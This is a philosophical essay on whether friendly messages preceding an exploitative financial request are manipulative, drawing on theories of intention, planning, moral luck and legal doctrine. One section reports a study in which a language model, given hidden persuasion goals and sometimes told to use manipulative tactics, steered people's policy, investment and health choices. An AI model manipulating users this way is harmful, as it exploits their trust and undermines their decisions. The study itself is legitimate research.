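At message three, the correspondent may not yet know whether Mara has any savings, so the intention is conditional: "I will ask if she turns out to be rich." The early messages still aren't innocent, because the correspondent has already decided to exploit her if she has money. Someone might object that nothing is decided until the savings come up, but a burglar who plans to take any jewellery he finds has already decided to steal, even though he doesn't know what the house contains.

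On the other hand, nearly everyone has conditional intentions towards their friends. Most people would ask a close friend for a loan if their child needed an operation, and that doesn't turn years of kindness into a scheme. The difference is whether the kindness depends on the prospect of asking. Most people would stay kind after learning that their friend had no money to lend, whereas the correspondent would stop writing to a penniless widow. If the correspondent keeps writing only because a request is possible, the comfort is for the sake of the request, however uncertain the request is.

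Suppose the correspondent writes to ten widows on these terms, finds that nine have nothing, and stops writing to those nine after a few kind messages. It follows that the correspondent has acted manipulatively towards all ten. Some will find this harsh, but the nine are in the same position as Mara in the abandoned case, except that the scheme ended for a different reason.

A person whose plan contains an "if" may still be undecided. Someone who thinks, "I might ask her one day, if I can bring myself to," resembles the consultant more than the burglar. Promissory fraud law requires a similar distinction between people who never meant to keep a promise and people who hadn't thought it through.

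The question is harder when motives are mixed. Gorin stipulates that Carlos cares only about Lucinda's favour, but a real correspondent might be sorry for Mara and also hope for the commission. If they would have written message three, word for word, out of sorrow alone, it is hard to call it manipulative merely because they also hoped for a sale. Few people think undertakers' condolences are manipulative, even though undertakers know that kindness is good for business. But if the correspondent would never have sent the message without the hope of a sale, some real sympathy doesn't excuse it.

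Undertakers also differ from the correspondent in that everyone knows their trade. Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulative, as when charity collectors don't mention how much of the money goes to their own salaries. The commission arguably becomes relevant once Mara starts confiding her worries about money. A correspondent with mixed motives might therefore send an honest message three and still act manipulatively a few messages later by not mentioning the commission.

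When a speaker would not have sent a message without both motives, a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was manipulative seems forced. Cohen's view that manipulation comes in degrees fits these cases better than Klenk's view that people either manipulate or don't and that only the wrongness varies.

### The same words, opposite verdicts

Message three is therefore manipulative in the planned case. It is also manipulative in the abandoned case, since both correspondents are doing the same thing for the same reason when they send it. Noggle builds this into his theory by taking acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as the basic notion. The Mistake Account also requires the influence to operate through a mistake, and Mara's false belief about the correspondent's motive may meet that requirement.

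The verdict on the messages can also change partway through the exchange. If the correspondent grows fond of Mara after message six and drops the scheme, messages seven to eleven are honest comfort. They still build on trust that the correspondent gained under false pretences in the first six, and the correspondent may owe her an explanation.

The opportunist's early moves are not manipulative, provided that the opportunist really had no further purpose. This is the hardest implication of the intention-based answer to accept. Mara could compare printouts of the planned and opportunist conversations and find no difference before message twelve, yet the first eleven messages would all be manipulative in the planned conversation and none would be in the opportunist's.

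The same message can be manipulative from one speaker and innocent from another, just as the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, and an envelope of cash can be a present or a bribe. We don't expect to tell which by examining the sentence or the envelope. But a lie contains a claim that others can check, whereas any evidence that message five is manipulative has to come from elsewhere, such as the notes, the commission agreement or the other widows.

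Because outsiders can rarely establish the speaker's intention, Noggle would rather teach people to examine their own motives and feel guilty about bad ones than set up a system of blame and punishment. Friends and family can sometimes tell what the speaker intended, but they usually have better ways to respond than blame. This does little to help Mara, because a correspondent who befriends widows to earn commission is unlikely to feel guilty, and someone like Joan would examine her motives and find nothing wrong.

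Another drawback is that Mara learns from the verdict only how the correspondent regarded her. Most people care about that a good deal, even when their savings are safe. But in the opportunist case, where every word was sincere, she trusts the correspondent just as much by message eleven and would find it just as hard to refuse.

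## Does the answer depend on what the move does to the listener?

The first eleven messages leave Mara in the same state in the planned and opportunist cases, so an answer based on effects must treat the two conversations alike up to that point. Some people will see this as an advantage, since Mara has to live with the messages' effects and may never learn what the sender was thinking.

But message three has more than one effect on her. She feels less alone that evening, and she becomes slightly more willing to do what the correspondent suggests, which outlasts the evening. If she later puts her savings into a bad fund, message three has also helped cause that loss, but only the loss comes as late as message twelve. Her sister could notice the comfort at once and, by asking careful questions, the growing willingness too, so an effect-based answer doesn't have to rely on hindsight.

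### Feeling better

A move can change someone's feelings without giving her reasons and still not be manipulative. Condolence cards do this, and so does flirtatiously asking for a date. Barnhill points out in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* that such flirting needn't be manipulative. Good therapy can also work this way. Noggle describes a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match what the patient already believes there is reason to do, and Noggle calls this therapy.

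A more careful version counts only feelings that don't fit the facts. In one of Barnhill's examples, a father makes his daughter feel guiltier about frightening her parents than he thinks she ought to, and she cancels a trip to Brazil. People also call films manipulative for making audiences sadder than the story deserves, even though nobody is trying to change what the audience does.

So a message could be manipulative when it is sent, even if it contains no request. If the correspondent had told Mara that nobody else would ever understand her, and she had felt lonelier than she had reason to, her sister could have objected that same day. The actual messages make Mara feel less lonely, and her relief is as fitting as her grief. On this version, therefore, none of the eleven messages is manipulative in any of the five cases, not even those the correspondent wrote to set up a sale.

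### Becoming readier to say yes

The planned correspondent wants message three to make Mara willing to go along with a later suggestion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model can build such willingness through politeness, flattery, mirroring and simulated empathy. It cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's observation that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like.

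El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two ways influence can hurt people. An *outcome harm* comes from what someone does or believes as a result. A *process harm* is damage to the person's decision-making itself, and they think manipulation causes some process harm even if nothing bad follows. Rational persuasion can lead to outcome harm without process harm, as when sound dietary advice ends in an eating disorder. Rapport is harder to classify. They think building it carries some risk of process harm, because the trust that makes people listen to good arguments also makes them easier to manipulate.

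Friends and therapists also make people more willing to comply, which creates the same risk. A client who gave a therapist's suggestions no more weight than a stranger's would get little out of therapy. Someone who has helped you move house three times can borrow your car without explaining why. If making a person more willing to comply were enough to count as manipulation, most good relationships would begin with manipulation.

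Barnhill uses the term *contextual weakness* for a disposition that usually serves someone well but is a liability in a particular situation. One can manipulate people by creating such a situation and then exploiting it. For example, a politician might list acronyms and obscure programmes until listeners long for a simple picture, and then hold up an alarming chart. Wanting a simple picture is normally harmless, and so is trusting a friend. Mara's trust is a weakness only towards someone who will misuse it. But Barnhill's formula requires the manipulator both to create the weakness and to make the person succumb to it. The early moves only create the weakness, and in the abandoned case nobody makes the listener succumb to it.

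How far the listener's readiness goes can show that she is in danger, but it is a poor test of manipulation. Suppose Mara's sister asks her, after message eleven, whether she would move her savings on her correspondent's word without talking to anyone else. If Mara says yes, something has gone wrong, whoever is writing to her, and a good therapist would be alarmed to hear a client say it. The sister can ask this before any request is made and without knowing what the correspondent is thinking. But the answer depends heavily on how lonely Mara was to begin with. A very isolated widow might say yes after two sincere letters from an old school friend who has manipulated nobody. A friend who learned this would have reason to be careful about money from then on.

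### Losing the money

If message three is manipulative only once Mara loses her savings, the verdict depends on things the correspondent couldn't control. Suppose there are two planned cases, and in both Mara decides to transfer the money. In one of them the bank's computers are down that afternoon, her sister happens to ring, and the savings stay where they are. Message three would then be manipulative only in the other case, even though the correspondent wrote the same words for the same purpose in both, weeks before the computers failed.

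Philosophers call this problem *moral luck*. Bernard Williams introduced the expression in 1976, expecting it to sound like a contradiction in terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains, we seem committed to judging people only for what they control, yet we constantly judge them by results. In Williams's best-known case, a painter based on Gauguin leaves his family for his art and can justify this, if at all, only by succeeding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* considers Williams's argument less successful than Thomas Nagel's, which starts from more ordinary examples.

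Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for the brakes, though his negligence is the same. Attempted murder likewise carries a lower penalty than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. Nagel holds that we can make one kind of assessment in advance, but another must wait for the outcome, because the outcome determines what the person has done.

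Nagel's account does not support judging message three by the later loss. He suggests that in cases of negligence and attempted crime, overall blame corresponds to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. A driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, but he has nothing to reproach himself for. The opportunist at message three is also without fault, so there is nothing for the loss to multiply, and Mara's ruin doesn't make the condolences blameworthy. The opportunist was subject to what Nagel calls luck in one's circumstances, since someone who never heard of the fund might have gone on writing kind letters for years, but that luck bears on message twelve.

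The correspondent is at fault in the planned case, and Mara's loss may well make us blame the correspondent more. Michael Zimmerman would reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one isn't, though both may be equally blameworthy. By the same reasoning, the correspondent who carried out the plan is responsible for the loss of Mara's savings and the one who gave up isn't, yet both wrote message three to set her up. If only the loss counted, the correspondent who gave up would not be at fault. Barnhill also reserves "manipulate" for attempts that succeed, but an attempt succeeds when it makes someone's thinking or feelings fall short of what they should be, which can happen without any loss of money.

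Mara might also escape a loss because the fund doubles in a year. She could be glad of the profit and still resent how she came by it. Barnhill describes a nurse who gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, even though it may save his life. Paternalistic nudges are small changes to the way a choice looks that steer people towards what is good for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics who call such nudges manipulative don't withdraw the charge when they learn that people benefit.

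### What is likely to be bad for her

A definition of manipulation can take Mara's interests into account without depending on how things turn out for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition from Barnhill's 2014 chapter on which manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically go against her self-interest, or are likely to in the present context. Because this definition uses "typically" and "likely", people can apply it when the move is made by forecasting the effect on her interests.

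Barnhill's draft uses two invented scenes to explain why self-interest matters. In the first, Karl Rove tells George W. Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected, and Bush invades Iraq for that reason. It is a terrible reason to invade a country, but Barnhill thinks Rove has only given Bush information and advice. In the second, Dick Cheney gets Bush to make the same decision by flattering Bush's image of himself as a cowboy, which Barnhill calls manipulation.

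Whether an effect is bad for someone can also depend on the decision it influences. Barnhill compares baking cookies before showing a house, so that the smell makes buyers keener, with putting fresh cookies in a bakery's open window. The smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house, so only the house seller is manipulating anyone. Likewise, Mara's warmth towards the correspondent is a bad reason to choose a fund but a good reason to write back, which is all she is deciding at message three.

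Any verdict at message three therefore needs evidence about what the correspondent will do. Mara's trust is likely to cost her money in the planned case but, as far as anyone could tell at that point, not in the opportunist case. If misplaced trust counts as falling short of an ideal, Barnhill's definition can distinguish these two conversations even though they have affected Mara identically, but only by using the correspondent's plan as evidence of what will happen to her. The definition also gives a sensible verdict on the abandoned case, because Mara was in real danger until the correspondent dropped the plan.

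Joel Rudinow proposed a different test in a 1978 article. He finally defined trying to manipulate someone as trying to influence her behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Barnhill retells Rudinow's example, in which Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie. Jones accuses her of trying to keep him at home, and she admits it at once.

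Mara's grief and loneliness could be weaknesses in this sense, and they are present from the first message. But anyone who comforts a widow responds to her grief, and therapists routinely work with people's weaknesses. Playing on Mara's weakness means using it to get her to act, which the opportunist isn't doing at message three. Rudinow's test also covers "supposed" weaknesses, so a correspondent who takes Mara for a pushover is playing on one even if she is a retired auditor who reads every prospectus. The verdict in this example therefore depends on what the correspondent thinks of Mara, although the test seemed to be about Mara herself.

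### Counting manipulative messages

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured process and outcome separately. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. In the investment task, which resembles Mara's message twelve, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to the model for at least five exchanges, and divided the sum again. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice.

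The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as talking people into the risky fund. Under *explicit steering*, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model.

The researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm. This measure covers more than the EU's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. As a proxy for outcome harm, the researchers recorded how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Because they couldn't ethically cause anyone serious harm, they measured only changes of opinion and small commitments, and some of the changes of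 opinion may have been sensible.

The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to the control group, with explicit steering before the slash and non-explicit steering after it. A figure of 1 means the outcome was equally likely among people who talked to the model and people who read the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved further towards the side they already leaned to | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
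| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Agreed to a step such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues, cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's messages under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. The extra cues seem to have had very little effect there. Among people whom the model was pushing further in the direction they already leaned, 56% moved substantially under explicit steering and 55% without it, compared with 47% of those who read the cards. None of the policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. But explicit steering did strengthen more people's preferences in finance and change more minds in health, where the model without it did no better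 than the cards and did worse on one measure.

Particular cues didn't reliably predict success either. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model wanted, while maligning some group, or casting doubt on what the people and institutions around the user say, was associated with more change of belief. These are only correlations, and a model may well use guilt once somebody is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative behaviour and its success should be measured separately. Their comparison of countries also suggests that compliance and conviction don't always increase together. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely to commit to something, though their beliefs had strengthened less.

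The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Comfort and rapport were not among them. The researchers chose these eight from the work of El-Sayed and colleagues after asking outside experts which mattered most for people's ability to deliberate. El-Sayed and colleagues list trust and rapport separately from manipulative strategies.

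Such a count would probably find nothing in Mara's first eleven messages. It might classify the twelfth as false urgency, because the correspondent wants the money moved "this week". That would be one message in twelve, or 8.3%, which is close to the model's rate when nobody had told it to manipulate. The figure would be the same in the planned and opportunist cases.

Scoring messages one at a time has some use, since the count of these cues clearly distinguished a model told to manipulate from one that wasn't. But another language model did the scoring, and it was about 95% accurate on clear examples and only 57% accurate on a set of borderline ones. The study also doesn't show that rapport influences people when the cues don't, because the researchers didn't measure rapport. They list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

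Adding comfort as a ninth cue wouldn't help much, because the count would then flag every sincere condolence as well as message three.

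## Can a plan be manipulative when no single step is?

The plan-based answer considers the whole course of action, because scoring Mara's messages one at a time leaves out what the correspondent was doing over those weeks. Swindles usually have stages, some of which look innocent on their own.

### How a plan fills up

Michael Bratman's account of planning suits this answer best. Anscombe had started from the intentional act and asked what makes it intentional. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) starts instead from intentions about the future, because people are "planning creatures" who settle many things in advance. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons why people plan. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it beforehand, and people have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

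Most plans are partial at first. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. Because he intends to fly, he has to find a way to get there, and his other plans limit his options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, which leaves a cab or a bus afterwards. He fills in these details as Sunday approaches, and he won't normally reconsider the trip itself unless something relevant changes.

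The planned correspondent can work the same way. Before the first message, the correspondent may have decided only to get Mara's savings into the fund, not how to win her trust. The sentence about the two cups helps win it, though nobody could have written that sentence before learning about her marriage. A message can therefore belong to a plan that didn't specify it. The plan also affects what the correspondent leaves out. A friend with no plan might at any point suggest that Mara ask her sister about the savings, but the planner has ruled this out. The opportunist's first eleven messages don't suggest it either, but only because it never came up.

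People also give up plans less readily than wishes. Bratman describes cases in which people would change their minds if they reconsidered, but they don't reconsider. He thinks this is often reasonable, since reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans. His example is a trip to the theatre, but schemers do the same. By message nine the correspondent may be fond enough of Mara to drop the scheme if they reconsidered it, but may still send message twelve because it is the next step in the plan.

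### From the sequence to the steps

On the plan-based answer, the manipulation is befriending Mara in order to sell her the fund, and message five is manipulative because the correspondent sent it as part of that plan. So a plan can be manipulative even when there is nothing wrong with any single message read by itself.

But "plan" can mean either an abstract pattern of actions or the state of mind of someone who has adopted that pattern, as Bratman noted in 1984. Bratman, Israel and Pollack keep the two apart in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), where they design an artificial agent with a library of recipes and a separate store of plans it has adopted. "Befriend, then ask" is a recipe. If fitting that recipe were enough for manipulation, the opportunist's message five would be manipulative, and so would driving a friend to hospital a year before asking him for a loan.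 The plan-based answer is therefore plausible only for plans that somebody has adopted.

That brings it close to the intention-based answer, but the two can still differ. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is sensible because each is difficult, but intending to hit both would be irrational. Since he is no more committed to one target than the other, he doesn't strictly intend to hit either, yet if he hits one, he does so intentionally. Now suppose the correspondent is writing to Mara and to another widow, and the fund has room for only one more investor. By the same reasoning, the correspondent doesn't strictly intend to get Mara's savings. If we ask only whether message five expressed that intention, we have to say no, even though the message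 was plainly a step in a plan to get one widow's savings.

A duty to do several things usually implies a duty to do each of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a teacher who ought to open the window and shut the door ought to open the window. Prohibitions are different, since nobody should get drunk and then drive home, but it doesn't follow that nobody should drive home. So the wrongness of the whole sequence isn't enough to condemn message five. Something further must connect the two, and in the planned case the connection is that the correspondent wrote message five for the sake of the sale.

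The same link covers the abandoned case, where the sequence was never finished. A pedestrian hit by a car one step from the kerb was crossing the road, even though he never got across. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the philosopher Michael Thompson thinks that intending to do something always consists in already being in the process of doing it, as the pedestrian was. That is doubtful for plans that need no preparation, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. But the correspondent in the abandoned case had already sent eleven messages, and so was clearly in the process of carrying out the plan.

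### Before message one, after message six, at message twelve

People often explain one thing they are doing by another. For example, someone might say he is boiling water because he is making tea. This suggests testing whether a message belongs to the plan by asking whether "because I was getting her into the fund" would be a true answer to "Why did you write that?"

If the correspondent adopts the plan before message one, the answer is true of all twelve messages. If the correspondent adopts it after message six, the answer is true from message seven onwards, even if message seven is exactly what a sincere friend would have sent. If the idea first arises at message twelve, the answer is true only of that message. Bratman and colleagues give their artificial agent two sources of options, which closely match the planned and opportunist cases. One component looks for means to ends the agent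 has already adopted, and the other proposes new options when circumstances change. When Mara says that her savings keep her awake, the planner learns how to raise the subject of the fund, while the opportunist notices an opportunity they had not thought of before.

It may be hard to say exactly when someone adopted a plan. Bratman points out that a person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but can't rationally intend both. Similarly, from message four onwards, the correspondent might want the commission and also want to be an honest friend to Mara. The plan begins only when the correspondent settles on pursuing the commission, and one sign of this is that they no longer consider anything that would spoil the sale.

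A plan adopted after message six does not include the first six messages, even if the correspondent now relies on them. A plan concerns what remains to be done, and nobody can decide now to have sent a message for a different reason. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that having an end gives us reasons to act for the sake of that end, and not merely to do whatever it requires. The correspondent couldn't have sent message five for the sake of an end that nobody had yet adopted. The correspondent can still use the text of earlier messages to make the sale, by counting on Mara to reread message five or by reminding her of the two cups when asking for the money. Similarly, a novelist can turn an old short story into the first chapter of a book, but writing the story years ago was not a step in writing the novel.

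So a plan can't include steps that were completed before someone adopted it. That person can still exploit their effects, and can make new narrative sentences about them true, meaning sentences that describe the steps in terms of later events.

### Where the opportunist goes wrong

If none of the first eleven messages belongs to a plan, the opportunist's wrong seems to lie in message twelve, where the opportunist conceals the commission, hurries Mara, and relies on trust that she gave to a friend. The same words from a stranger would be just a pushy advertisement, but this doesn't mean that some of the wrong lies in the friendship, because innocent events can make a later act worse. For example, stealing from someone who has invited you to dinner is worse than stealing from a stranger, even though there was nothing wrong with accepting the invitation.

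A second view is that the correspondent also wrongs Mara by not telling her that the relationship has changed. She began confiding in someone who wanted nothing from her, and that person now wants her savings. This adds little if the correspondent thinks of the fund and asks within the same few minutes, because mentioning the commission would have told her what she needed to know. It matters more when time passes. A correspondent who adopts the plan after message six could tell her in any of the next five messages and doesn't. Mara might also turn down the request and keep writing about her worries. If the correspondent is waiting for a better moment to ask again, her trust is misplaced in every exchange, even when nobody mentions money.

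At message three, the correspondent who had planned the exploitation should have dropped the scheme or stopped writing. It is hard to say what the opportunist should have done differently at that point, though Mara may feel that the later exploitation made all the earlier messages wrong too.

Mara's feeling still reflects a real loss. If the correspondent had never made the request, she could have kept those messages and been glad of them for years. By exploiting them, the correspondent takes that away from her too. This makes message twelve worse than the harm to her savings alone would make it, but it doesn't make message three wrong. The opportunist therefore wrongs her through the request and any concealment before or after it.

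### Expecting to give in

Some people don't plan to exploit anyone but know themselves well enough to expect that they will. A correspondent who sells the fund for a living might have twice befriended bereaved people, promised himself not to mention the fund, and mentioned it anyway. He sincerely wants to comfort Mara, but he expects to mention it to her too. Should he write to her at all?

Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In Smith's version, a graduate student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will write mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get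 no offer. This is what would happen if she agreed, even though she is able to write the comments.

*Actualists* hold that what we ought to do now depends partly on what we would in fact do later, so Procrastinate ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that it depends on what we could do later, so she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. The correspondent's best course is to comfort Mara and never mention the fund. The next best is not to write and to leave her to her sister, who means well but handles grief clumsily. The worst is to comfort her and then ask for her savings. Actualists would tell him not to write, because he would go on to ask. Possibilists would tell him to write but not to ask.

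Both positions have awkward consequences. Possibilists tell Procrastinate to take a first step that will lead to the worst result. They can add that she ought to decline given that she won't write the comments, but they still say that her unconditional duty is to agree. Actualists seem to let unreliable people off lightly, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being someone who wouldn't carry it out. Standard versions of actualism even imply that a murderer ought to kill one person today if he would otherwise freely kill ten tomorrow.

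Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept two verdicts, according to a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). Procrastinate ought to say no, and he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but he can still do everything he ought. His reason for saying no is that he wouldn't write after saying yes, and if he did say yes and write, he would no longer have that reason.

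That is less helpful to someone deciding whether to send the first message. The actualists' advice seems better here, because Mara is the one harmed if the correspondent overrates his self-control. But he may have other options. Philosophers called *securitists* ask which actions a person can secure now by forming the right intentions. He could mention the commission in his first message, or have his firm bar him from selling to her. If that would reliably stop him, he can write to her with a clear conscience. He may also be unsure what he would do, and *Probabilism*, a recent proposal for settling the dispute, starts from the idea that the future is open. An even chance that he would yield would be a strong reason not to write to a widow with savings, but a remote chance would hardly be a reason at all.

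Even if the weak-willed correspondent ought not to write, the comfort he offers isn't necessarily manipulative. Bratman's discussion of two bombers, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, helps to show why. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will destroy the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths as a means. Suppose Mara mentions at message eight that her sister has to approve any transfer. The correspondent with a plan now has a new problem to solve, while the weak-willed one is relieved. The comfort he offers isn't a means to the sale, though it may be reckless.

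The planned correspondent can't use weakness as an excuse in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which Procrastinate would accept the request only by deciding at that moment to make a false promise. One early form of actualism implies that she should decline. On Smith's later view, she ought to accept and write the comments, because she controls which decision she makes at that moment. That seems right for Mara's case too. The correspondent can't treat the coming request as a regrettable fact about the future, because it will come only as a result of a decision that the correspondent could reverse before writing anything more.

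### Can harmless parts make a wrongful whole?

It may still seem odd that eleven messages that did Mara no harm could be parts of a wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shot made a difference, but both acted wrongly because together they killed him.

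Parfit's more elaborate examples concern torture. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but the turns together cause severe pain. The torturers then change their system so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, although no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks each torturer is acting just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days. He says the least controversial explanation is that each belongs to a group who together inflict great suffering.

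We don't need this appeal to a group when there is only one speaker. Under the new system, no torturer inflicts all of any victim's pain, so Parfit has to consider what the torturers do together. In the Bad Old Days, one torturer turned a victim's switch a thousand times, so we can add up what that torturer did. Likewise, one correspondent sent all twelve messages and can't escape blame by pointing out that most were harmless.

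But adding up the steps works best when each one does a little of the same harm. That would be the case if each message had made Mara trust her sister slightly less, too little for her to notice, until she would ask nobody but the correspondent. The eleven messages she actually received don't add up this way. If the correspondent had stopped there, Mara would have been less lonely than before, whereas a torturer who stops after five hundred turns leaves his victim in fairly severe pain.

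To exclude irrelevant people, such as Fred Astaire, Parfit defines a group that together causes harm as the smallest one of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have occurred. Applied to messages, the smallest set is message twelve alone, because without it Mara would have kept her savings. Strangely, this excludes the first eleven messages even in the planned case. Parfit's argument therefore answers the objection that harmless parts can't make a wrongful whole, but it doesn't identify which harmless parts share in the wrong. To identify them, we need to know which messages the correspondent sent as steps in the plan.

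One of Parfit's conditions does apply to a single speaker. Under his principle, the torturers act wrongly only if each knows the combined effect of their acts and believes that enough of the others will act. The correspondent with a plan knows at message three what is supposed to follow, and the opportunist doesn't. The same condition distinguishes the handover case, in which the comforter doesn't know that anyone will ask Mara for her savings, from a conspiracy. If two people agree that one will comfort Mara and the other will ask for the money, the comforter knowingly takes part in what they do to her together, and Parfit's reply applies to them much as it does to the torturers.

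## How does the law date the wrong when a lawful beginning is followed by abuse?

If the opportunist's wrong begins at message twelve, the earlier comfort stays innocent whatever happens later. English judges once took nearly the opposite view of people who entered land, holding that in some circumstances a visitor who misbehaved had been a trespasser from the moment he walked in. Courts and legislatures have since dated similar wrongs in several other ways. But lawmakers also have to consider proof and deterrence, so the date they choose isn't always when they think the person began to act badly.

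### The carpenters who refused to pay

Six carpenters ordered and paid for wine and bread in a tavern, then ordered more and refused to pay, according to LawTeacher's student summary, *The Six Carpenters Case*. John Vaux sued for trespass, so the court had to decide whether the refusal had made the carpenters' entry wrongful.

*The Six Carpenters' Case* (1610) set different rules for entry permitted by law and entry permitted by the owner. If the law gives someone authority to enter and he abuses it, he becomes a trespasser *ab initio*, meaning from the beginning, and is liable for the entry itself as well as for what he did afterwards. If the owner gives the permission, the visitor is liable only for the abuse. The first rule might have applied to the carpenters, who had not paid a tavern bill, because the law allowed anyone to enter a tavern. They won because the judges also held that an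 omission, such as not paying, can't make anyone a trespasser from the beginning.

Mara herself let her correspondent in by writing back. Even under the law of 1610, by the closest analogy, the correspondent would be liable for message twelve but not for message three.

The judges' reported reason was that outward acts reveal inner secrets, so the later abuse showed what the visitor had intended when he entered. On their account, the abuse was evidence of a bad intention that had been there all along, and did not change the entry itself. This is the intention-based answer combined with a very strong rule of proof. The visitor had no chance to show that he had come in honestly and changed his mind, so under such a rule an opportunist would be treated as if he had planned the abuse from the start.

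Smith (1917), in *Surviving Fictions*, criticizes this reasoning. He argues that if proof of the later abuse settles the matter whatever the visitor intended, his intention is irrelevant, and judges who say they are inferring it have changed the law. Smith also repeats an objection from 1816 that if misconduct is evidence of an earlier bad intention, it must be equally good evidence when the owner invited the visitor in. He quotes another writer who blamed the whole fiction on "the misplaced ingenuity of some medieval pleader".

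Smith thinks a different justification is better, though perhaps not good enough. An owner who gives permission can protect himself, but he can't turn away someone whom the law lets in, so the law should protect him against abuse by that person. In *Esty v. Wilmot*, a Massachusetts decision of 1860, Hoar gives the same reason for treating officers strictly. A citizen has to submit to an officer acting under legal authority, so an officer who abuses that authority forfeits all the protection it gave him. This is a sensible way to restrain officers, but it doesn't imply that they did anything wrong before the abuse.

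Later judges were reluctant to extend the doctrine, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McGuire v. United States* (1927) shows. Prohibition agents with a valid warrant seized several gallons of liquor from McGuire's premises. They illegally destroyed all of it except a quart of whiskey and a quart of alcohol, which they kept as evidence. McGuire argued that the destruction had made the agents trespassers from the beginning, so the court couldn't use the two quarts against him. The justices disagreed. They called the doctrine a fiction for penalising people who misuse legal authority and treated the seizure of the two quarts as separate from the destruction of the rest.

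So trespass *ab initio* gives little support to the idea that message three became manipulative at message twelve. The judges who announced the rule said they were uncovering an earlier intention, and its later defenders mostly wanted to deter abuse.

### Broken promises and false ones

Promises raise the same problem, and American courts have dealt with it differently. Ayres and Klass (2006), in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, explain that a promise usually puts the speaker under an obligation and implies that the speaker intends to carry it out. If the speaker has no such intention, the implied statement is false as soon as the promise is made, and the speaker may be liable for *promissory fraud*. What the speaker does afterwards doesn't change whether the statement was true.

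*United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016) tested this principle in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had promised in its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, that the loans it sold them would be of investment quality. In 2007 Countrywide introduced a faster way of approving loans, called the "High Speed Swim Lane". The government presented evidence that senior managers knew many of the resulting loans were bad and sold them anyway. A jury found fraud, and the trial judge imposed penalties of more than $1.2 billion.

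The appeals court reversed the judgment. Even when it read the evidence in the way most favourable to the government, it found only a deliberate breach of contract. The government hadn't tried to prove that Countrywide meant to break its promise when it signed the contracts, and hadn't identified any false statement after that.

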